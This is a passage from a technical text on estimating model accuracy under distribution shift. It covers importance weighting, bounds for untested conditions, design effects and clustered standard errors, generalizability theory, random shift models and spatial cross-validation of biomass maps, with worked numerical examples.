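and the estimate is Σ *w*(*xⱼ*)*gⱼ* / Σ *w*(*xⱼ*), where *gⱼ* is 1 if the model answers input *j* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. When there are only a few conditions, the weight is *dᵢ*/*tᵢ*. In the test with equal counts the weights are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 for A, B, C and D, and the result is again 86%. For images or text, nobody knows the two probabilities, so analysts often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. Errors in that classifier then become errors in the weights.

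### The cost of extreme weights

A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size of a weighted test. If every result has the same variance *σ*² and the results are independent, the variance of a weighted average is *σ*² Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². An average of *m* random draws has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the test with 25 examples per condition, this is 100² / 120, or about 83. The true figure is about 118, since 118 random draws would give the same standard error of 3.2 points. The rule gives too low a figure here because it leaves out the gain from fixing the number of examples per condition. It also assumes that results are equally variable in every condition, but the most variable condition, D, has the smallest weight.

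The rule is more useful as a warning about lopsided test sets. Suppose the evaluator has 970 easily collected examples from A and only 10 each from B, C and D. The weights are 0.4 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The rule gives an effective sample size of 71, close to the true value of 67. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 30 examples outside A.

The evaluator can reduce that uncertainty by capping the weights, at the price of some bias:

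| Weights on the 1,000 examples | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.4 points | 0.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Capped at 5 | +3.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Capped at 10 | +0.4 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Full | 0 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |

A cap of 10 does better than full weighting here, partly by luck. It gives B and C too little weight and A and D too much, and the resulting errors nearly cancel. An evaluator who didn't know the true accuracies could not tell which cap was best.

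The weights can become far more extreme when inputs have many dimensions. Yao and Tikhonov (2026) note in *Post-stratified importance sampling* that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mismatch between the sampled and target distributions. In their example, two normal distributions have the same mean, and the variance of the weights is infinite if the target's standard deviation is at least 1.41 times that of the sampled distribution.

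When a few weights are huge, the usual error bars are unreliable as well as the estimate, because those weights determine the estimated variance and a sample may by chance contain none of them. Yao and Tikhonov address this by stratifying on the weight itself. They fit a smooth curve for the average outcome at each weight and a separate model for how often large weights occur. This improved both the estimates and their error bars in simulations, but it requires formulas for the two distributions, which a model evaluator rarely has.

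### Conditions with no examples

Weighting cannot correct for a condition with no test examples, because there is no measured accuracy to weight. If the condition's share of deployment is known, the evaluator can still bound deployment accuracy, as with the test on A alone. When the test covers A, B and C but not D, the tested conditions contribute 38 + 27 + 15 = 80 percentage points and D contributes between 0 and 10, so deployment accuracy is between 80% and 90%.

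The width of this range equals the untested share of deployment, here 10 points. With A alone, the range is 38% to 98%. Adding B narrows it to 65% to 95%, adding C narrows it to 80% to 90%, and adding D leaves the single value of 86%. Covering more conditions can increase the bias of a plain average, but it can only narrow these bounds. They narrow fastest when the evaluator tests the largest conditions first. Sampling error in the tested conditions adds further uncertainty.

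A common shortcut is to drop the missing condition and rescale the other weights to add up to one. This assumes that the model does as well on D as it does on average on the other inputs, and it gives 80% / 0.9 = 88.9%, which is 2.9 points too high. If the evaluator can defend a weaker assumption, such as that D is no easier than C, the upper limit falls from 90% to 87.5%.

The bounds are useful only when the untested share is small and roughly known. They are of little use for the safety tests discussed earlier. Kaur concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench sample a narrow and partly redundant region of hostile prompts, so an evaluator who combined the two would still leave most kinds of user query untested.

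### Wrong shares and mixed conditions

A weighted estimate can be wrong if the shares used as weights are out of date. Suppose the deployment mix changes from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 30, 25, 25 and 20%. Accuracy in use falls to about 82%, while the old weights still give 86%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.15, which limits the error to 0.15 × 35, or about 5 points. Outdated shares are easy to correct because the evaluator can apply new ones to the old results without labelling more data.

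Differences within a condition are harder to detect. Suppose condition C makes up 20% of deployment inputs, and the model is 90% accurate on half of those inputs and 60% accurate on the other half. If all the test examples labelled C resemble the easier half, the score for C is 90% instead of 75%, and the weighted estimate is 3 points too high. This error isn't visible in the results, because the weights are correct and every condition has examples.

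Splitting C in two would solve this if the evaluator knew which feature to split on. In polling, according to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), the choice of characteristics for post-stratification matters more than the choice of statistical model, and a limited census can make good characteristics hard to find. Finer splits also leave fewer examples in each condition. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 conditions, so a test set of 1,000 examples must leave at least 24 of them empty.

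### Reweighting across 65 research sites

The assumption that accuracy within a condition stays the same rules out concept shift. An evaluator with no labelled deployment data cannot check this assumption. Researchers can check the equivalent assumption when many sites run the same study, because they can then compare against the true result at each site.

In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used data from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments on their own participants. The data covered 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at a target site using all the data from the other site but only participant characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, from the target. An evaluator who has labelled test data but only unlabelled deployment inputs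 is in the same position.

They judged the predictions by their 95% *prediction intervals*, ranges that should contain the target site's result 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored all differences between sites contained the result too rarely. Intervals calculated after reweighting the participants to match the target site also fell short of 95%, and for some hypotheses they did worse than the unadjusted ones, because the calculation underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Reweighting also did not consistently move the predictions closer to the true results.

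Jin and colleagues counted how often the intervals succeeded, so they don't report a single percentage of the differences explained. They do cite a 2023 study of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler, 2023) examined several replicated behavioural experiments and found little evidence that measured characteristics explained why results differed. In some of those experiments the data were too noisy to tell, and in others there was strong evidence that unrecorded characteristics mattered.

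*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that weighting for differences in patients' recorded characteristics did little to help models trained at one hospital predict readmissions at another. The study measured the quality of the predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether weighting improves estimates of a model's performance.

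The measured characteristics were still useful in another way. Jin and colleagues expressed the difference between two sites' participants as

measured shift = √( average over characteristics of (difference in means / standard deviation)² )

They then divided the difference in results that remained after reweighting by the standard deviation of the part of the results that the characteristics did not explain. This remaining shift was smaller than the measured shift for most pairs of sites. It tended to be larger where participants differed more in their recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues attribute this to many small, unintended disturbances that affect both recorded and unrecorded characteristics.

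The pattern leads to a simple interval:

reweighted estimate ± measured shift × standard deviation of the unexplained part

These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. If the same rule held for model tests, an evaluator could use it to widen error bars. The standard deviation of the classifier's correctness within conditions is about 0.33, so with a measured shift of 0.1, the interval would extend 3.3 points on either side of the weighted score.

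That transfer is untested, and there are reasons for caution. The two projects measured psychological effects at sites that were trying to follow the same procedure, whereas a model may move from a clinic in one country to a clinic with different equipment in another. In a third dataset, for which researchers deliberately picked 13 different groups of participants, the rule held, but the intervals were much wider than necessary. The rule also fails for a test set matched to deployment on every recorded characteristic, because the measured shift is zero by design while the unrecorded differences could be any size.

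### Filling thin conditions with a model

When a condition has only a few examples, an evaluator can use data from other conditions to help estimate performance on it. Survey researchers do this with *multilevel regression and post-stratification*. They fit a statistical model that pulls the estimate for each small group towards those of similar groups, then average the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population.

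Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a related method, *empirical Bayes*, on language models. For each subgroup of questions it combines the direct score with a regression prediction based on the other subgroups:

estimate = *b* × direct score + (1 − *b*) × prediction, where *b* = *A* / (*A* + *σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the direct score, and *A* is the average squared distance between the predictions and the subgroups' true accuracies. A large subgroup has a small *σ*², so its direct score gets most of the weight.

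Fogliato and colleagues drew small samples from large question sets 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full sets. On multiple-choice questions, the method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of direct scores and 20% lower than that of regression alone. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and most still had at least 90% coverage, against a target of 95%. The method did worse than direct scores on free-text answers in BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, with a mean squared error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0010.

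These are averages over many subgroups, and the estimate for an unusual subgroup can be far off. Suppose the true accuracy on D is 60%, but a regression on the other conditions predicts 80%. With 10 test examples from D, the direct score has a variance of 0.024. If *A* is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical prediction error of 10 points, then *b* is 0.29 and the expected estimate for D is 74%. This adds 1.4 points of bias to the weighted total. With 1,000 examples from D, *b* would be 0.98 and the expected estimate would be 60.5%. Smoothing therefore hides a condition's low accuracy most when the test set has few examples from that condition.

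A more ambitious approach is to generate extra test cases. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on a real test set of tabular records, such as those of patients or bank customers. They used it to produce synthetic records for small subgroups, then tested the model being evaluated on those records. For subgroups defined by two characteristics at once, such as young women, the average error in estimated accuracy was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data alone.

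They also estimated how models trained on American cancer records would perform on British ones. They gave the generator the British distribution of some characteristics, and it filled in the rest from patterns in the American data. These estimates had an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.258 when they used the score on the American test set and 0.180 when they resampled the American records to match the British ones. Three methods that used complete but unlabelled British records had errors between 0.201 and 0.249.

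The American test set contained no extra information about Britain, so the improvement came from the British statistics and the generator's assumptions. One assumption is that the remaining variables, including the outcome, depend on the known characteristics in the same way in both countries. Jin and colleagues found that the equivalent assumption often failed between research sites. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude concept shift from their method and warn that synthetic data can fail when there are only a few real examples. They suggest training several generators and using the spread of the resulting estimates as an error bar. But if the real test set contains nothing from D, every generator has to extrapolate from A, B and C, and the estimates may be close together but wrong.

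## When the conditions are themselves a sample: more conditions or more examples

Weighting requires a list of the deployment conditions and their shares, which often nobody can write. A company selling pneumonia-detection software doesn't know which hospitals will buy it over the next five years, and the provider of a language model can't foresee every kind of request. The evaluator can instead treat the tested conditions as a sample of the possible deployment conditions, just as the examples are a sample of the inputs within each condition. On a limited budget, the evaluator has to choose between testing in more conditions and testing more examples in each.

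### The variance of the score

Suppose a very large number of hospitals will use a classifier. Its accuracy over all deployment inputs is 86%, but its true accuracy varies from hospital to hospital. The *between-condition variance*, τ², measures this variation. The evaluator draws *k* hospitals at random, with probability proportional to each hospital's share of deployment inputs, then draws *m* examples at random from each and averages all the results.

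The score in hospital *j* is

*sⱼ* = *aⱼ* + *eⱼ*

where *aⱼ* is the true accuracy there and *eⱼ* is the sampling error. Over random draws of hospitals, *aⱼ* has a mean of 86% and a variance of τ². The sampling error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of a single result within a hospital, averaged over hospitals. The two parts are uncorrelated, so *sⱼ* has variance τ² + σ²/*m*. Averaging *k* independent hospitals divides this by *k*:

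variance of the score = τ²/*k* + σ²/(*km*)

More examples from the same hospitals shrink only σ²/(*km*). More hospitals shrink both terms.

Let τ be 8 points, so that τ² is 0.0064. A single right-or-wrong result has a total variance of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. Differences between hospitals account for 0.0064 of that, which leaves σ² = 0.114. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 examples among hospitals.

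| Hospitals | Examples from each | Error from the choice of hospitals | Error from the choice of examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.0 points | 1.1 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 points | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The usual formula for error bars assumes independent draws and gives 1.1 points in every row. That figure is right for 1,000 hospitals but about seven times too small for one hospital.

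With ten hospitals, the standard error cannot fall below 8/√10, or 2.5 points. Taking two examples from each of 100 hospitals, 200 in all, would give as small a standard error as taking unlimited examples from ten.

The gain from more hospitals depends on τ. If accuracy varied by only 2 points between hospitals, 1,000 examples from a single hospital would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and drawing them from ten would reduce it to 1.3. If accuracy did not vary at all, using more hospitals would not reduce the standard error.

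The formula also assumes that there are far more hospitals than the test could include. If the model will serve only 20 equally busy hospitals and the evaluator tests ten of them, the error from the choice of hospitals is 1.8 points instead of 2.5. Testing all 20 removes this error, and the evaluator then has a full list of conditions with known shares.

### What grouped examples are worth

The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping examples into conditions inflates the variance, compared with the same number of independent draws. Independent draws would have a variance of (τ² + σ²)/(*km*). Dividing the variance of the grouped score by this gives

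design effect = (*m*τ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²) = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The quantity ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between the results on two examples from the same condition. (Meng's identity uses ρ for a different correlation, between correctness and inclusion in the sample.) In the hospital example it is only 0.053, but with 100 examples from each hospital the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.053, or 6.3, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 160. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *k*/ρ, so each hospital contributes the equivalent of at most 19 independent draws, however many examples come from it.

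The survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised the design effect in the 1960s. Survey organisations saved on travel by interviewing several households in the same neighbourhood. Because neighbours tend to resemble one another, each extra interview there added less information than an interview elsewhere. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, cites Kish's formula as a reason not to count repeated answers to one question as separate evidence.

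An evaluator can estimate the inflated error without knowing τ or ρ, by calculating *clustered standard errors*. Miller's guide to error bars recommends them for language-model tests whose questions come in related groups, such as reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. On some popular tests, Miller found, they were more than three times the size of the usual ones. When every condition supplies the same number of examples, the calculation reduces to

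clustered standard error = √( Σ (*sⱼ* − *s*)² ) / *k*

where *s* is the overall score. Suppose five hospitals supply 100 examples each and the scores are 95%, 90%, 86%, 82% and 72%. The average is 85%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The squared deviations add up to 304, so the clustered standard error is 17.4/5, or 3.5 points.

Even a standard error of 3.5 points is too low on average, because the five scores are closer to their own average than to the true one. Replacing *k*² with *k*(*k* − 1) corrects for this and gives 3.9 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it assumes a well-estimated standard error. With five conditions, the *t*-distribution gives 2.78 instead. The 95% interval is then ±10.8 points, compared with ±3.1 from the usual formula.

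Didenko and colleagues cite the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a common rule that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. Didenko and colleagues also report that with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. With a single group, the formula gives a standard error of zero because there is no spread between conditions to measure.

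Whether to cluster by condition depends on how the conditions were chosen. An evaluator who covers every deployment condition doesn't need to, even if accuracy differs greatly between them. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals of about ±0.7 points for leading language models on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, although each model's scores differ significantly across 12 teaching skills. Those intervals would need to allow for the choice of skills only if the score were used to estimate performance in language teaching generally, rather than on those 12 skills in those proportions.

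### When a new condition costs more than an example

With free choice, the formula always favours one example from each of as many conditions as possible. In practice a new hospital may require a contract, an ethics review and someone to extract the images, while another image from a hospital already in the test costs little. Suppose opening a condition costs as much as *c* examples. A test then costs *k*(*c* + *m*), and the variance is (τ² + σ²/*m*)/*k*. For a fixed budget, *k* is proportional to 1/(*c* + *m*), so the evaluator needs to minimise

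(τ² + σ²/*m*)(*c* + *m*) = τ²*c* + σ² + τ²*m* + σ²*c*/*m*

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best *m* = √(*c*σ²/τ²)

For the classifier, σ²/τ² is about 18. If a new hospital costs as much as 50 examples, the best number of examples per hospital is about 30. This number does not depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should add hospitals and keep taking about 30 examples from each. The table shows what a budget worth 1,200 examples can buy.

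| Examples per hospital | Hospitals | Total examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.0 points |
| 30 | 15 | 450 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 3.1 points |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 4.1 points |

The design with the most examples is the least accurate. But *m* does not have to be exact, since anything from 10 to 100 examples per hospital gives a standard error within 18% of the lowest. That helps because the evaluator has to guess τ before the test.

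Educational testers have worked on the same allocation problem for decades. An examination board that wants reliable essay marks can set more essays or hire more raters per essay. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, treats an exam's essay tasks and raters as samples from larger universes of possible tasks and raters. A *generalizability study* estimates how much of the variance in marks comes from each source, and a *decision study* uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other exam designs.

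*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a decision study to find out whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. Its reliability coefficient is

*G* = σ²_P / (σ²_P + σ²_PI/*n*_I + σ²_PM/*n*_M + σ²_ε/(*n*_I *n*_M))

σ²_P is the variance between prompts, which the audit is meant to measure. The other terms are errors from the choice of repeats (I), errors from the choice of models (M) and residual error (ε). As in the hospital formula, the audit can reduce each error only by sampling more of its source.

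Some sources can matter much more than others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, which read information from a language model's internal activity. Its coefficient would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited variation in the prompt text around the items. Repeating the same question often helps least. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the coefficient from 0.347 to 0.365.

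Comparing two models usually takes fewer conditions than measuring the accuracy of either one, because a difficult condition, such as a hospital with poor images, tends to lower both scores. If two classifiers' accuracies each have a standard deviation of 8 points across hospitals and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 8 × √(2 × 0.1), or 3.6 points. With ten hospitals, the standard error is about 1.1 points for the difference and 2.5 points for each model's accuracy. The larger error still applies when an evaluator needs to know whether a model is accurate enough to use. In GYROval, the ranking of models stayed much the same across topics, roles and languages even when absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

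### The same error as bias and as variance

The gap between accuracy at one hospital and accuracy in deployment can be a bias or a source of variance, depending on how the test is repeated. If the evaluator returns to the same hospital each time, the gap stays the same, so it is a selection bias that more examples cannot reduce. If the evaluator draws a new hospital each time, the gap changes from test to test, and its spread is part of the variance, which is why τ² appears above as a variance.

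The earlier four-condition classifier shows how the two fit together. Testing only A, B, C or D gave biases of +9, +4, −11 and −26 points. An evaluator who picks one condition at random, with probabilities equal to the deployment shares, has an average bias of

0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 11 − 0.1 × 26 = 0

The average squared bias is 129, so the standard deviation of the bias, τ, is 11.4 points for this classifier. Choosing the condition fairly makes the biases cancel over all the tests that the evaluator might have run, but an evaluator who draws D still gets an estimate that is 26 points too low.

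Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, make the same distinction for estimates carried from one population to another. Their estimator is biased given the population the analyst has, but over random draws of populations this bias averages to zero and counts as variance. They therefore use weights to correct systematic shifts and pool datasets to reduce random ones.

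The figure by Brown and colleagues is right if conditions enter the test by a fair random draw. The typical size of the bias is then τ/√*k*, which shrinks as the test covers more conditions but does not depend on the number of examples per condition. The direction of the bias is unknown.

The biases do not average to zero if the draw is unfair. Picking A, B, C and D with equal probability gives an average bias of −6 points, the same as the plain average of equal counts. More often, evaluators pick conditions that are easy to reach. Suppose every hospital that agrees to take part is a teaching hospital with modern scanners, and the classifier is on average 4 points more accurate in such hospitals than in deployment. If accuracy among them still varies by 8 points, a budget of 1,000 examples gives these results:

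| Teaching hospitals | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |

Each added teaching hospital shares the 4-point advantage, so adding more of them can't cancel it. Clustered standard errors don't reveal it either, because they measure how much the teaching hospitals differ from one another. More teaching hospitals only narrow the interval around the wrong value, as extra examples do in a narrow test set. Adding a few hospitals of a kind the test has left out would be more useful.

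Psychologists made a related mistake with words, which Herbert Clark described in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A typical experiment compared two kinds of words, such as nouns and verbs, by showing a few dozen of them to many participants. The statistical test treated the participants as a sample but the words as fixed. If the chosen nouns happened to be easier than the chosen verbs, the difference would reappear with every new group of participants who saw the same words, even though it might not hold for nouns and verbs in general. Clark argued that anyone who wants to generalise to a language must treat the words as a sample too.

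Whether a condition is fixed or sampled depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) examines automated marking in an exam where each candidate writes two essays. A candidate's uneven performance on the two tasks counts as error if they are a sample of possible tasks, but is part of what the exam measures if the exam will always have these two tasks. A design can also combine fixed and sampled conditions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) keeps two types of writing task fixed and treats the raters and the particular tasks within each type as random. Similarly, an evaluator could fix the five languages a product supports and sample the kinds of request within each.

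### The random shift model

Clustered standard errors require labelled conditions, but an evaluator often has a single dataset and knows only that its source differs from deployment in many small ways. *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2023) proposes a model for this situation. The model divides all possible input-answer pairs into many small groups that are equally common in deployment. It then gives each group a random weight, which makes the group somewhat more or less common in the test distribution, with no direction favoured in advance. The dataset is a random sample from this test distribution.

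Over both the random weights and the random sampling, the average of any quantity in the dataset has the right expected value, but its variance is larger than usual by a factor δ²:

variance = (δ²/*n*) × (variance of the quantity in deployment), where δ² = 1 + (*n* − 1)δ²_dist

The number δ²_dist measures the strength of the shift. The formula for δ² has the same form as the design effect for a test set from one condition, with δ²_dist in place of the intraclass correlation. For 1,000 examples from one hospital, δ²_dist = 0.053 gives a δ² of about 54, which raises the standard error from the usual 1.1 points to 8.1.

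In the model, δ² is the same for every quantity. This follows from a symmetry assumption that any two events equally likely in deployment have equally variable probabilities in the test distribution. If a tenth of deployment patients are over 80 and a tenth of deployment images are blurred, then both shares must vary by the same amount from one possible test set to another. The proof also requires the shift to have little effect on very rare events. A new scanner that blurs images but leaves the patients unchanged would violate the symmetry assumption. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this assumption strong, but weaker than the usual assumption of no shift.

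One average from one dataset is not enough to estimate δ², because a large sample from the altered mix looks just like a large sample from an unaltered one. Jeong and Rothenhäusler calculate the same quantity in several ways that would agree if there were no shift and no sampling error, and use the disagreement to widen the interval. With only a few estimates, the interval becomes very wide. An evaluator who has unlabelled deployment inputs can instead measure the shift in recorded characteristics, as Jin and colleagues did. The symmetry assumption then justifies applying the same δ² to accuracy.

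In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) checked whether real shifts have this form. For each of many combinations of recorded variables, they divided the difference in average between two sites by the standard error expected without a shift. The results should follow a standard normal distribution if there is no shift, and a normal distribution with a larger spread if the shift is random in the model's sense.

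Daily sales of 50 items in ten stores largely fitted the model. Medicare payments to hospitals in California and in other states partly fitted it, with some differences more extreme than the model allows. In US health surveys that measured lead in people's blood, 2001 and 2005 looked almost like samples from one population, but comparisons such as 1999 with 2015 or 2017 clearly did not fit. This may be because a long gap leaves time for many changes in the same direction. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest a mixture of random and other shifts, but only as one possible explanation.

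Jin and Rothenhäusler tested how well intervals based on random shift predict results at new sites. The intervals had reliable coverage in one of the two replication projects that Jin and colleagues had used, while intervals based on reweighting alone did not. The project's organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold, so large systematic differences were unlikely. Coverage also met or exceeded the 95% target for the 13 deliberately different groups of participants from the earlier study. When data from one US state were used to predict the share of people in another who earn over $50,000, the intervals improved on reweighting but still fell short for several states, including California and New York.

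These checks concern sales, payments, incomes and psychological effects, and none measures a model's accuracy on a test set. They support random shift as an approximation when the shift has many small causes, and suggest that the approximation fails when one large cause dominates.

Random shifts can also depend on one another. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, extend the model to several datasets whose shifts can be correlated. They used data on gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors, treated each tissue as a dataset, and compared how strongly pairs of genes varied together in different tissues. Within one group of tissues, a straight line explained 71% of the variation, and in another comparison it explained 2%. They suggest shared donors and closeness between tissues as reasons for the correlation.

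For a test set, correlation limits the benefit of more conditions. If the deviations of any two conditions have correlation *r*, the variance from the choice of conditions is

τ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With *r* = 0.25 and τ = 8, the error cannot fall below 4 points, so no number of such hospitals can give a smaller error than four independent ones. Ten hospitals that belong to one chain and use the same scanners and software may provide little more information than two or three of them would.

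An evaluator who does not want to assume that shifts are random can plan for the worst case. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give an interval for the average of a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1:

average ± (1.96/√*n* + √(2*d*))

Here *d* is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The term √(2*d*) does not shrink as *n* grows. A limit of 0.01 adds 0.14 to each side of the interval, as much as the sampling error of about 190 examples. The interval holds for every shift within the limit, including shifts in one direction, but the evaluator has to choose *d* in advance. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann warn that worst-case analyses are often too conservative, because the most damaging shift can change a result substantially even when it is very small.

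### The average condition and the next one

A company that sells software to hundreds of hospitals may care about average accuracy, in which case it needs a confidence interval for the average over conditions. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software cares about accuracy in that hospital, so it needs a prediction interval for one new condition. Medical researchers sometimes report both intervals when they combine results from many hospitals.

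The true accuracy in a new hospital differs from the average by an amount with variance τ², and the estimated average has an error of its own. For a new hospital drawn from the same population, the two are independent, so

variance for a new condition = τ² + τ²/*k* + σ²/(*km*)

Suppose the evaluator knows τ and tests ten hospitals with 100 examples each. The 95% confidence interval is ±5.4 points and the prediction interval is ±16.6. With 100 hospitals and 10 examples from each, they are ±2.6 and ±15.9. The prediction interval never becomes narrower than 1.96 × 8, or ±15.7 points, however large the test, because τ² measures real variation in the model's accuracy between hospitals, not sampling error. To predict accuracy in a particular hospital more closely, the evaluator needs information about that hospital, preferably including some labelled examples.

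An interval of ±16.6 points around an average of 86% extends past 100%. Analysts usually avoid this by calculating the interval for the log-odds of a correct answer and converting it back to a percentage, which makes the interval longer below the average than above it.

People who read a confidence interval as a prediction interval will find that new results fall outside it more often than they expect, as the results of Jin and colleagues across research sites illustrate.

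In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate τ from the spread of the condition scores. That spread includes sampling error, so the estimate is

estimated τ² = (variance of the *k* condition scores) − σ²/*m*

with zero in place of any negative result. The table shows how unreliable this is when the true τ is 8 points and each condition supplies 100 examples. It assumes that the condition scores are normally distributed and uses *t*-multipliers with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval widths are typical values.

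| Conditions | Range of 95% of estimates of τ | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 16.3 points | ±21.6 points | ±40.6 points |
| 5 | 0 to 14.1 points | ±10.8 points | ±24.7 points |
| 10 | 3.3 to 12.2 points | ±6.2 points | ±19.1 points |
| 50 | 6.1 to 9.8 points | ±2.5 points | ±16.3 points |

With three or five conditions, an evaluator can easily get an estimate of zero for the variation in performance between conditions and conclude that the model performs equally well everywhere. Taking more examples from each condition helps little, since even with unlimited examples the estimate from five conditions would range from 2.8 to 13.4 points.

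Studies of language models often have about this many conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of *scaffold*, the software that manages a model's prompts and tools. In one version of the analysis, the generalizability coefficient was 0.58, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.87. The interval is so wide that a model's position relative to the others might be fairly stable across benchmarks and scaffolds, or not stable at all.

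An evaluator who can test only a few conditions can use a value of τ from earlier tests of similar models across many conditions. That value may be wrong for the new model, because τ depends on the model as well as on the conditions. It is still likely to be closer to the truth than the zero implied by the usual error bars.

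## Experiments that change what the test set contains

The formulas so far predict how far a test score will be from the model's true accuracy, given the conditions the test covers. To check them, a researcher has to know the true accuracy and change which conditions the test covers without changing its size. Few studies do both. Ecologists have come closest, because of a dispute about how to check the accuracy of maps.

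### Forest maps with a known answer

Ecologists map the weight of living trees across a region (the *above-ground biomass*) by measuring some plots on the ground, training a model to predict the measurements from satellite and climate data, and applying the model everywhere else. They often can't spare data for a separate test set, so they use *cross-validation*. They divide the plots into groups called folds, train on all folds but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. They usually assign plots to folds at random.

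In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) objected to random cross-validation folds. Their model, based on inventory data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa, appeared to explain 53% of the variation in biomass with random folds, but only 14% when each fold was a cluster of neighbouring plots. They also tested single locations after removing all training data within a set distance. The model explained about 15% of the variation when that distance was 50 km and almost none when it was more than 100 km. A second model given only map coordinates did about as well as the first, so the first had probably learned little from the satellite and climate data beyond where each plot was.

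Ploton and colleagues had measurements only where inventory crews had worked, so they could not calculate the accuracy of the whole map. The 53% figure may be about right for forest next to the plots, and the 14% figure for forest far from them.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the entire area. They trained a model on 500 one-kilometre squares drawn from the map and compared its real error with the estimates from several kinds of cross-validation. They did this 500 times for each of three layouts, with the squares placed on a regular grid, at random, or in clusters.

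Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates for the grid and the random layout, but overestimated the model's performance when the squares were clustered. Holding out whole regions underestimated performance in all three layouts, and removing all training squares within 350 km of each test square underestimated it even more. A separate random sample of 500 squares from the whole area gave unbiased estimates in every layout, as the theory predicts, even though some of its squares lay close to training squares.

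### Why the estimates err in both directions

In mapping, distance from the training data acts as a condition. Suppose a model's average error is 20 tonnes per hectare close to a training plot, 60 far from any plot, and 90 in places whose climate or soil is unlike anything in the training data. These figures are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Layout of plots | Share of map that is close, far, unfamiliar | True average error | Random folds | Held-out regions |
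|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 100%, 0%, 0% | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Clustered | 50%, 50%, 0% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Clustered with large gaps | 20%, 30%, 50% | 67 | 20 | 60 |

With random folds, nearly every test plot has training plots beside it, so the estimate covers only short distances from the training data. Holding out regions tests the model only at long distances. Both tests are narrow, and the bias of each depends on how much of the map lies at distances it leaves out.

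Holding out a region also means testing a slightly worse model than the one used to make the map, because the tested model is trained without that region's data, while the final model is trained on all the data.

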